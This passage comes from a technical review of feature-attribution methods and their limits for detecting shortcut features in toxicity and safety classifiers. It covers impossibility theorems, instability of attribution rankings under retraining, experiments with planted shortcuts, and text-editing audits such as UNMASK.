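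Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same, and the alternative that it rises. The user sees only the attribution and may use any rule to decide whether to reject the null.

Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the null, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem is that

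$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and rejects the null at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which reaches this limit. So no rule for reading the scores has a better guarantee than random guessing.

The proof requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also requires a class of models that can combine any behaviour inside that range with linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

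### A flat detector and a steep one

With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Suppose a detector reads one number, a measure of how alarming a message's wording is. The message has $x=1$ and the baseline is $x=0$. Here are three invented detectors, whose outputs follow straight lines between the points shown:

| Detector | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score for the message |
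|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Steep near the message | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flat near the message, lower at the baseline | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The flat detector and the steep one both score 0, although changing the wording by 0.2 moves the steep detector's output by 0.4. The third detector is as insensitive to small changes as the flat one, but it scores 0.5. A developer who took a high score as a sign of sensitivity would wrongly pick the third detector over the steep one.

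The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score, we can give the model a straight slope outside the neighbourhood and adjust that slope until the average over the baseline produces the chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the constructed model can be a sum of one-feature functions. A model that fits the null can therefore have the same scores as one that fits the alternative. A rule that uses only the scores rejects the null with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$.

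Different models can share an attribution, because any short summary of a complicated model will also fit many others. More surprisingly, models that share an attribution can differ in exactly the respect the user wants to test.

The problem also occurs in simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the curves $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at $x=1$ differs from the sign of the slope for at least a quarter of these curves.

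### Spurious features and very small changes

One application of the theorem resembles the problem of detector-only features. A hospital might worry that a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease, and want to know whether changing the watermark has no effect on the output or moves it by at least $\varepsilon$. The theorem applies because a flat function represents the first possibility and a sloped function the second. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can therefore do no better than guessing between them in the worst case.

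The hospital already knows that the watermark has nothing to do with the disease and only wants to know whether the model responds to it. This is the question about $D$ in the comparison of $H$ and $D$, so the theorem shows that even the half of the comparison that needs no harm proxy can go wrong.

Plain gradients can be used to reliably distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the changes to the input are small enough, because a gradient is the slope at the input. How small the changes must be depends on the model. In the table, the gradients at $x=1$ are 0, 2 and 0, which is correct for all three detectors. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the changes are, because their scores still depend on the model's output at a distant baseline.

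A gradient measures how the output responds to infinitely small changes in the input, but replacing a word moves its embedding a finite distance, so the gradient at the old word may be a poor guide to the output at the new one. The gradient of the detector's verdict is even less useful. The verdict has only two values, so its gradient is zero for almost every text, flagged or not. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the gradients of such piecewise constant functions as an example of an uninformative explanation. It adds that even a perfectly faithful explanation can contain no information beyond the prediction.

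### Tests on trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case, so training might never produce a model like the steep detector. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images.

For each network, the researchers took 20 test examples. For every feature they tested, they made 20 copies of each example, shifting that feature by up to 10% of its range, and used the outputs to measure how the network actually behaved. They counted the network as sensitive to a feature if its output varied more than in 80% of a set of comparison cases. They then tested whether they could predict this sensitivity from the size of the feature's attribution score, trying 40 cut-offs. In a second task, they used the scores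 to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with one that set every feature to its minimum, and a user could not have known this in advance. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies) sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but all the methods were close to chance on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are simpler, which makes their gradients more informative.

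These results are good evidence that the theorem matters for more than contrived functions, but none of the datasets contained text. On the images, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers tested only ten pixels per example. One word probably matters more to a detector than one pixel does to an image classifier, so attribution scores may work better for words than they did in these tests.

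### Words as features

Text also fits the theorem's conditions less well, because the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. If the feature is whether a word is present, and the baseline is a text without it, the feature has only two values. With a single feature of this kind, the score is exactly the effect of deleting the word.

With several words, the difficulty returns because the words can interact. For example, Shapley values did not predict the effect of a single deletion on the detector that either the content or the alarm word could trigger. Integrated Gradients works on embeddings, which are continuous, so the theorem applies to it directly. The proof also extends to groups of features, such as all the numbers that make up one word's embedding.

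A developer can avoid much of this by choosing a baseline that matches the question. If the baseline is the same message with only the alarm word replaced, every other feature scores zero. By completeness, the alarm word's score then equals the whole difference in output, which is the effect of the replacement. But the developer could get the same number by running the detector on both messages and subtracting.

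### Querying the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach in general. The user states precisely what they want to know, then runs the model on enough changed inputs to find out. To learn whether a model responds to a feature, the user runs it with $n$ random values of the feature from a range of width $\delta$. If any output changes, the model is sensitive to the feature.

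This test never raises a false alarm about a model that ignores the feature, so its specificity is 1. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and that the user wants to detect responses of size $\varepsilon$ or more. Bilodeau and colleagues then give the sensitivity as

$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The formula assumes that the largest response is not at the edge of the range. If it is, each run is half as likely to find it, and getting above 90% takes eleven runs instead of five.

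The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten features, under the same assumption about edges. They also prove that no general strategy for choosing the inputs can do much better in the worst case.

Single features are easier to test in text, because a developer can list the replacements of interest. If a word has 30 candidate replacements, the developer can test how the detector responds to each in 30 runs. Testing every combination for two such words takes 900 runs, and this may be necessary when either word alone is enough to trigger the detector.

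Queries also work on any harm proxy, including human labels. Text-editing searches for detector-only features use this by running both the detector and the proxy on each edited text.

### Rankings that change with retraining

So far, the model has stayed fixed. But developers retrain detectors, and may hope that what they learned about an old version still applies to the new one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a limit on this for features that carry overlapping information. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values across many inputs, and define three properties:

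- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training process might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce one model that scores feature $j$ above feature $k$ and another that scores $k$ above $j$. A complete ranking must rank one of the two above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If it is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for the model that scores $k$ higher, so it is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

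Correlation between features makes such reversals likely. If two features carry the same information and play the same role in the data, each should rank first in about half of the trained models. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. But correlation alone is not enough. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but differed in importance, and swapped in only 2% of comparisons. In a dataset of about 32,600 loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

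To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if the order of any correlated pair differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

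Caraker and colleagues describe 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every pair that is just over the threshold. But pairs below the threshold can also appear to exceed it. By their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of doing so. One such pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, and a dataset with many features can have dozens. This may partly explain why the larger datasets look so much worse.

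Neural networks may be less stable than tree-based models. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across retrained networks, compared with 37% for the tree-based models. Sampling noise in the SHAP estimates explained little of this, since recomputing the scores for one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable. *Signal or noise?* likewise found a correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of heart-trace classifiers trained with different seeds.

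The evidence for text is more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on a sentiment task and ranked words by how much attention they received. The ranking was unstable for 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words. Attention is not one of the usual attribution scores, and they call the result preliminary. In a separate test with 50 tree-based classifiers of newsgroup posts, the top-ranked word was unstable for 60% of the posts.

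### Content and alarm words that occur together

Caraker and colleagues did not study moderation data, but the theorem plausibly matters there, because harmful content and alarm words often occur together. Imagine that they always do in the training set, and that two training runs produce these detectors:

$$D_1=0.7\,\text{content}+0.3\,\text{alarm word}$$

$$D_2=0.3\,\text{content}+0.7\,\text{alarm word}$$

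Detectors $D_1$ and $D_2$ both give 1 to every harmful training text and 0 to every harmless one, so they are equally accurate on these texts. An accurate attribution ranks the content first for $D_1$ and the alarm word first for $D_2$, so no single ranking can be right for both detectors unless it ranks the two features equally.

The rankings differ because the detectors differ. With a threshold of 0.5, $D_2$ flags a harmless text that contains the alarm word and misses a harmful one that doesn't, while $D_1$ classifies both correctly. The theorem allows an attribution to describe each detector faithfully and rules out only applying one detector's ranking to the other. A developer who finds a shortcut in one version therefore has to check for shortcuts again after retraining.

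This also limits Caraker and colleagues' conclusion about audits. They argue that when features are correlated and similarly important, checking a single model for reliance on a proxy for a protected attribute amounts to a coin flip. That is fair if the audit's conclusion is meant to hold for every retrained version of the model. But two auditors checking differently trained versions could reach opposite conclusions and both be right about the version they checked.

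Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting features as tied when the average does not separate them. In the example, averaging the scores for $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives each feature 0.5, which describes neither detector. The average could still help someone repair the training data, because it shows what detectors tend to learn from it. Training 25 copies of a large guard model would be expensive.

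Real moderation data is less symmetrical than the example. Only the content makes a text harmful, so training should favour it over the alarm word if enough texts contain one without the other. In one simulation by Caraker and colleagues, one feature's true effect was larger than the other's by 1. The order of the two features never flipped at a correlation of 0.9, but it flipped 27% of the time at 0.95 and 48% at 0.99. The exact figures are uncertain, because there were no flips at 0.95 in another simulation in the same paper with the same difference in effect.

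A detector can probably learn a single alarm word more easily than whatever makes a passage dangerous, so attribution might rank that word first for every retrained detector. That ranking would be faithful, stable and complete, even though the word affects only the detector and not the harm. A developer therefore can't treat stability under retraining as evidence that a feature causes harm.

Caraker and colleagues show that separating the effects of two correlated features takes ever more experiments as the correlation approaches 1, if changing one feature still tends to change the other. When an experimenter can intervene on one feature independently, the number of experiments no longer depends on the correlation. Replacing an alarm word while leaving the content alone is such an intervention, provided that the new wording does not change the harm.

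Such an edit can find detector-only features that the detector needs. Suppose a detector counts the violent words in a message and subtracts the usual count for that forum, so that it does not flag every post on a forum for crime writers. The usual count may have no association with harm, but the detector needs it to interpret the message's count. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give non-zero scores to suppressors. Those scores correctly show that the detector uses the usual count, but a developer who mistook it for a shortcut and removed it would make the detector worse.

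## Planted shortcuts in a toxicity classifier

Another way to test an attribution method is to plant a shortcut in a classifier's training data and see whether the method finds it. Bastings and colleagues did this, checking whether each method ranked the planted shortcuts first. One of their datasets was Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, so this part of the experiment comes close to testing a safety detector.

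They used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. Both are much less capable than today's language models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the choice of model can matter.

### A classifier with a known shortcut

The experimenters choose a rule, for example that one invented token means "toxic" and another means "not toxic". They pick a random comment, choose one of the two labels at random, insert the matching token somewhere in the comment and give the comment that label regardless of its content. They add enough of these altered comments to make the dataset 20% larger. Then they train one classifier on the combined data and another of the same design on the original data alone.

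To verify that the first classifier had learned the rule, Bastings and colleagues tested both classifiers on comments that all contained the shortcut. The labels were random, so the rest of the comment did not help predict them. Across all their datasets and rules, the classifiers trained on the mixture labeled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%. The planted shortcuts lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments by only 0.2 percentage points from 93.2%, so it still used the rest of the text.

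The planted tokens are detector-only features by design. They have no meaning and cannot make a comment more toxic, but they determine the classifier's output.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** The presence of one token decides the label.
- **Token in context.** The token decides the label only if a second, specific token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Two tokens are both present, and the label depends on which comes first.

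The two-token types imitate shortcuts that other researchers had found in film-review classifiers, which relied on ratings such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone would not show that a review was negative. To teach the classifier that one token was not enough, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these rules into ordinary texts without changing the labels.

The accuracy check is less conclusive for the token in context. Every comment in that test contains both tokens, so a classifier that ignored the second one could also get a perfect score. But for each of the two toxicity classifiers, at least one attribution method almost always ranked both tokens at the top, which would be unlikely if the classifier used only one.

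Another possible problem is that a harmless comment may contain the token for "not toxic". The classifier could then reach its verdict from either the token or the rest of the comment, so a method could reasonably give the token a low score. Bastings and colleagues repeated the tests with shortcuts that always contradicted the comment's original label, and the results were very similar.

### Which methods found the tokens

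The main measure is precision. If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision is the share of them that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over $n$ test comments:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other gets 0.5. Random scores got between 0.03 and 0.07 on the toxicity data. The table gives the precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order:

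| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, best settings | 0.70, 0.50, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
| LIME, best settings | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.70 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT and the worst of the four on the LSTM. Gradient times input did badly on BERT but found the single token every time on the LSTM. Someone who tested the methods on only one classifier would have chosen the wrong method for the other, even though both had the same training data and shortcuts.

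A method can also pass the easiest test and fail a slightly harder one. LIME always ranked the single token first on BERT, but its precision fell to 0.59 for the token in context. On average, a reader would have needed to check the top 77 tokens in LIME's ranking to see both planted tokens, while the top two were enough with the gradient norm.

The settings mattered almost as much as the method. The gradient for each token is a list of numbers. For the single-token shortcut on BERT, taking the norm of this list gave a precision of 0.99, while taking the average gave 0.41, perhaps because positive and negative values cancel. Bastings and colleagues argue that this choice explains why another group found single-token shortcuts in BERT only 12–13% of the time.

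Integrated Gradients scored between 0.12 and 0.70 on BERT, depending mostly on the baseline. The all-zero baseline that the method's inventors recommend for text gave the same results as plain gradient times input. A baseline of BERT's mask tokens did better, at least when the target was the raw score. On the LSTM, the all-zero baseline worked best. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps made almost no difference in either case. More computation did help LIME, whose score for the single-token shortcut on BERT rose from 0.67 to 1.00 when the number of altered texts increased from 100 to 3,000.

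Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has residual connections, which let information skip layers, but they did not test this. They also used a single training run for each result, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful, though a gap as large as 0.99 against 0.37 is harder to dismiss.

### The same problem in newer models

The gradient norm's success on BERT did not carry over to later language models. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The gradient norm succeeded 78% of the time on a small version of BERT, 59% on a small version of GPT-2, and 28% on Llama-3.2-1B, where random scores would have succeeded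 24% of the time.

AttnLRP did best on the Llama model, with 88%. It passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the parts of each layer. A different method did best on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results varied so much between model families. Their test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so because of the subject, whereas Bastings and colleagues verified what their classifiers used.

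In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues gave six language models prompts with ten worked examples. Nine fitted two possible rules, and the tenth showed which rule was right. The gradient norm often identified that tenth example better than Integrated Gradients did, but no method was reliable across models and tasks, and gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models.

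Removing examples one at a time generally worked best, but it also made mistakes. Without the decisive example, a model often fell back on a default rule. In one task, Gemma-2-2B without that example still answered 98% of the questions correctly when its default rule was the right one, and 0.5% when it was not. In the first case, removing the decisive example changed little, so the example seemed unimportant. Similarly, if a detector has a strong tendency to flag certain topics, removing a harmful detail could change its output so little that the detail seems unimportant.

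These models are not recent either, but there is little reason to assume, without a new test, that a method that worked on one guard model will work on the next. A developer can plant shortcuts in a copy of the training data, train a second detector on it and see which method and settings find them. This shows only that the method can find the kind of shortcut the developer planted, in a detector that resembles the real one. Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of particular tokens, and a detector might also rely on something more diffuse, such as the tone of a message.

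### Shortcuts the user does not know about

In a planted-shortcut test, the experimenter knows which tokens to look for, but a developer examining a real detector usually doesn't. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies this harder case in image classifiers, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The researchers planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

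To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this moved more than 85% of those images into the shortcut's class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and every class.

The experimenters compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. For networks that relied on the tag in hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the blurred background, they scored between 0.13 and 0.21. The attribution methods missed the blur even though the experimenters knew exactly where it was.

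The methods also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on photographs of dogs, the gradient maps scored 0.76 against the ideal map for normal networks and 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which kind of network produced the map. This may be partly because a tag has sharp edges, which some saliency maps highlight whatever the network has learned.

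Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps apparently raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier, and the median stayed at 3 when people were also warned about possible shortcuts. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received this warning and used a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance.

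The study therefore supports using attribution to check a specific suspicion about a visible feature, if the user examines inputs containing the feature and computes attributions for the class it points to. For a text detector, this would mean collecting messages with the suspected word and computing attributions for the "harmful" score. Messages without the word might not reveal the problem.

### Information that people cannot see

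Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain the necessary information even if people cannot see it. They also criticized the similarity scores. In a simple test case, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000. A high score can therefore mean very little, which weakens the numerical evidence in the study they were answering more than its human ratings.

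Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. Random guessing would be right half the time.

With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the reader was right 72% to 83% of the time on a dataset of simple flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for images from other classes that did not contain the shortcut, even though the researchers could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

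This is good evidence that relying on a shortcut can alter a network's attributions in ways people do not notice. It is less useful to a developer, because the reader learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. A developer who could supply such examples would already know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that researchers need new ways to extract the information.

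Later work has tried to do this by looking for patterns across many inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks and compares how three models rank the blocks over a whole dataset, using statistical tests instead of inspection by eye. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) searches for sounds that recur in the explanations of an audio classifier. It clearly identified three of the four shortcuts its classifiers had learned, but for the fourth, wind, it reported only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on classifiers without shortcuts.

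### Counterfactual modality attribution

In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for predictions that depend on the input in an unusual way. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, is for classifiers that take an image and a text together as input, such as an X-ray and its report. The classifiers in their experiments use Gemma-3-4B, a more recent language model that also accepts images.

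The method begins by searching for small, realistic edits to the image and the text that together change the prediction. It then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited parts. Write $L_{\text{both}}$ for the log-odds of the original prediction when neither part is edited, $L_{\text{image}}$ when only the image is left as it was, $L_{\text{text}}$ when only the text is, and $L_{\text{none}}$ when both are edited. The image contributes $L_{\text{image}}-L_{\text{none}}$, and the text contributes $L_{\text{text}}-L_{\text{none}}$. Whatever is left of the total change is the contribution of the combination:

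$$(L_{\text{both}}-L_{\text{none}})-(L_{\text{image}}-L_{\text{none}})-(L_{\text{text}}-L_{\text{none}})$$

Suppose the log-odds are 3 for the original input, 2 with only the text edited, −1 with only the image edited and −1 with both edited. The image then contributes 3, the text 0 and their combination 1, which add up to the total change of 4 in the log-odds.

The image may contain the best evidence, so a large contribution from it is not suspicious in itself. The method therefore compares the three contributions with those for a reference set of other inputs and flags the most unusual predictions for review. The threshold is roughly the share of the reference set that is at least as unusual.

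Hasić and colleagues planted a small corner marker or a telling line of text in 2% of the inputs to a digit classifier, and a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-rays. They tested the method on inputs where the classifier had followed the shortcut against the other evidence:

| Threshold | Image shortcuts flagged | Text shortcuts flagged | False positives, digits | False positives, X-rays |
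|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 73.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 81.0% | 4.4% | 6.7% |

The false-positive rates come from only 15 digit inputs and 10 X-rays, each explained three times with different random seeds. Zero false positives among 15 inputs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

Some older methods did much worse in the same review procedure. Hasić and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gradient times input scored 0.71 on the digits and 0.46 on the X-rays. Counterfactual modality attribution scored 0.99 and 1.00, but so did InterSHAP, an existing method that also separates the image, the text and their combination. The edits therefore seem to add little to detection, and their advantage is that they show where the shortcut is. The edited region overlapped almost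 perfectly with the corner marker, and removing the marker changed one prediction from 0 to the correct digit, 7.

The method would probably work less well on a common shortcut, because it flags unusual predictions. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut behind many predictions may look normal. Each of their reference sets contained only four examples of each shortcut. If a moderation classifier reacted to the same alarm word in a third of the posts it flagged, those posts could make up much of the reference set.

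Separating image from text is also too coarse when an alarm word and harmful content appear in the same caption, because both count towards the text's contribution. The edits are more specific and might remove only the alarm word. But like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewrites, they are chosen to change the classifier's prediction, whether or not they make the post less harmful.

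## Finding detector-only features by editing text

Text edits can reveal detector-only features if someone also checks that the harm stays the same. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) take this approach without attribution scores. They list patterns that a classifier might rely on, remove each one from real texts while trying to preserve the correct label, and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

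### From proposed patterns to tested ones

First, the language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur in the texts but should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text, so it can run automatically on a whole dataset.

A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each program against its description and sends faulty programs back for rewriting. Statistical tests then select patterns associated with a particular label. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it, and the association must also hold on held-out texts. On CivilComments, a public set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, 223 distinct patterns remained from 1,695 proposals, and the ten highest-scoring went on to the next stage.

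A pattern can correlate with a label in the data even if the classifier doesn't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore check whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments more often when they contain the pattern. If it does, GPT-4o makes a small edit meant to remove the pattern and preserve the label. A program then checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the original label. If the pattern remains or the labels differ, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

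Let $b$ be the pattern's program, $D$ the classifier's probability of "toxic", $y$ the comment's original label and $\hat H$ the label that the checking model gives. The effect of the pattern is the average of

$$D(x')-D(x)\quad\text{where}\quad b(x)=1,\ \ b(x')=0,\ \ \hat H(x')=y$$

over pairs of an original comment $x$ and its edited version $x'$. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits lower $D$ by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

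This comes close to the definition of a detector-only feature, because it measures how $D$ changes when the checking model's judgment of harm stays the same. The match is inexact because a label with two values measures harm only coarsely, so a comment can become milder and still count as toxic. The result is also an average over many comments, so it describes what the classifier relies on in general and does not explain why it flagged any single message.

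### Ten patterns in two toxicity classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a better training procedure. Both classifiers used all ten patterns. The table gives the average drop in the probability of "toxic", in percentage points:

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Seven patterns about identity or prejudice | 43.0 to 52.1 | 42.6 to 51.0 |
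| Derogatory terms | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Frequent second-person address | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

The human annotation of CivilComments covers eight identities. The seven patterns in the first row, found without that annotation, match all of them except "male" and "female". The other three patterns have no counterpart in the annotation, so a developer who checked only the annotated identities would not have found them.

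These drops can overstate the effect of a single pattern. When a comment contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them together, and the method credits each removed pattern with the whole drop. Suppose one alarm word adds 0.3 to a detector's score and another adds 0.1. Removing both lowers the score by 0.4, and the method credits each word with 0.4. Four of the seven identity patterns involve race, so their similar figures may come largely from the same edits.

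Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the drops as upper bounds on what each pattern contributes. This is reasonable if all the patterns push the score in the same direction, as they seem to here. The bound would fail for the invented three-feature detector, where removing the alarm word and the polite wording together lowers the score by only 0.1, although the alarm word alone contributes 0.4.

A stricter test removes one pattern and leaves the others in place. On BERT, nine of the ten patterns still had a significant effect, the exception being interjections ($p=0.068$). The drops of 43 to 52 points, however, come from editing the patterns jointly.

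### Insults are hard to classify

Derogatory terms had the largest effect, but they are the least convincing example of a detector-only feature, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced with something else. The second is the chance that adding the feature to a text would produce the label.

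A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, and a good classifier should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A good classifier has to use it together with the other words.

Insults are more like "not", because taking the insult out of an abusive comment often makes it harmless. An editor who must keep the comment toxic therefore has to express the hostility in some other way. The 67-point drop may mean that the classifier misses hostility without insults, which is a real fault. It may also mean that the edited comments are milder, in which case the lower score is partly justified. Both are probably true to some extent.

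Joshi and colleagues show how much such compensating changes can matter. They tested RoBERTa on two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but the second does not follow from the first. RoBERTa got 56.2% right on one set and 93.6% on the other. The first set also required handling constructions that were rare in RoBERTa's training data, so the low score does not measure only the model's reliance on shared words.

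### Patterns that failed the test

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same method on two sets of film reviews and found patterns made up of words of praise or criticism. These patterns were strongly associated with the label, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen occurred often enough to test, eight in the first dataset and five in the second, and none had a significant effect on BERT. The average changes were 0.67 and 0.26 percentage points. Retraining the classifier to rely less on the eight patterns lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

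Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that the classifiers have learned to ignore these correlations is stronger than the result supports. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so they usually replaced a word of praise with another expression of praise. A classifier that treats both as praise will give the same output, even if it relies heavily on words of praise. The result does suggest that these words are not detector-only features, which is what a developer needs to know, but it comes from a single training run of one model.

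A pattern can also fail the test because too few edited texts pass the checks. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the pattern with the strongest association, an odds ratio of 10, failed on both classifiers, with only 27 edited texts available. Its average drop was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for a pattern that passed with 421 texts. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. Three other patterns in this task, which BERT used and RoBERTa did not, are better evidence that a pattern's association and its use by a classifier can differ.

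### Accuracy after retraining

A developer who knows which patterns a classifier relies on can try to retrain it to stop relying on them. Ravuru and Srivastava used the programs to pick a set of training comments in which each pattern was equally common among toxic and harmless comments, then retrained only the classifier's last layer on that set. They divided the comments that mention each of the eight identities into toxic and harmless, which gave 16 groups, and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

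BERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study reached 70.1% on the worst group using hand-labelled groups, so the automatic patterns did about as well as human annotation.

The stricter editing test may have contributed little to this gain. BERT scored 70.7% with all ten patterns instead of only the nine that passed the test, and results varied by two or three points between training runs. GPT-4o's proposals seem to have mattered more. Replacing them with single words that had a strong statistical link to toxicity, and applying the same filter, gave 68.2%.

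Another method retrains the classifier alongside a simple model whose only input is the patterns, so that the classifier learns what the patterns can't explain. Compared with the same procedure using simpler lists of patterns, it was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but up to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the lower accuracy on toxic comments to a weaker link between identity and toxicity in the classifier, which then misses more of the abuse aimed at these groups. A group's name can be part of the harm in an attack on that group, even though it may be a detector-only feature in a harmless comment.

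### Evidence from inside the detector

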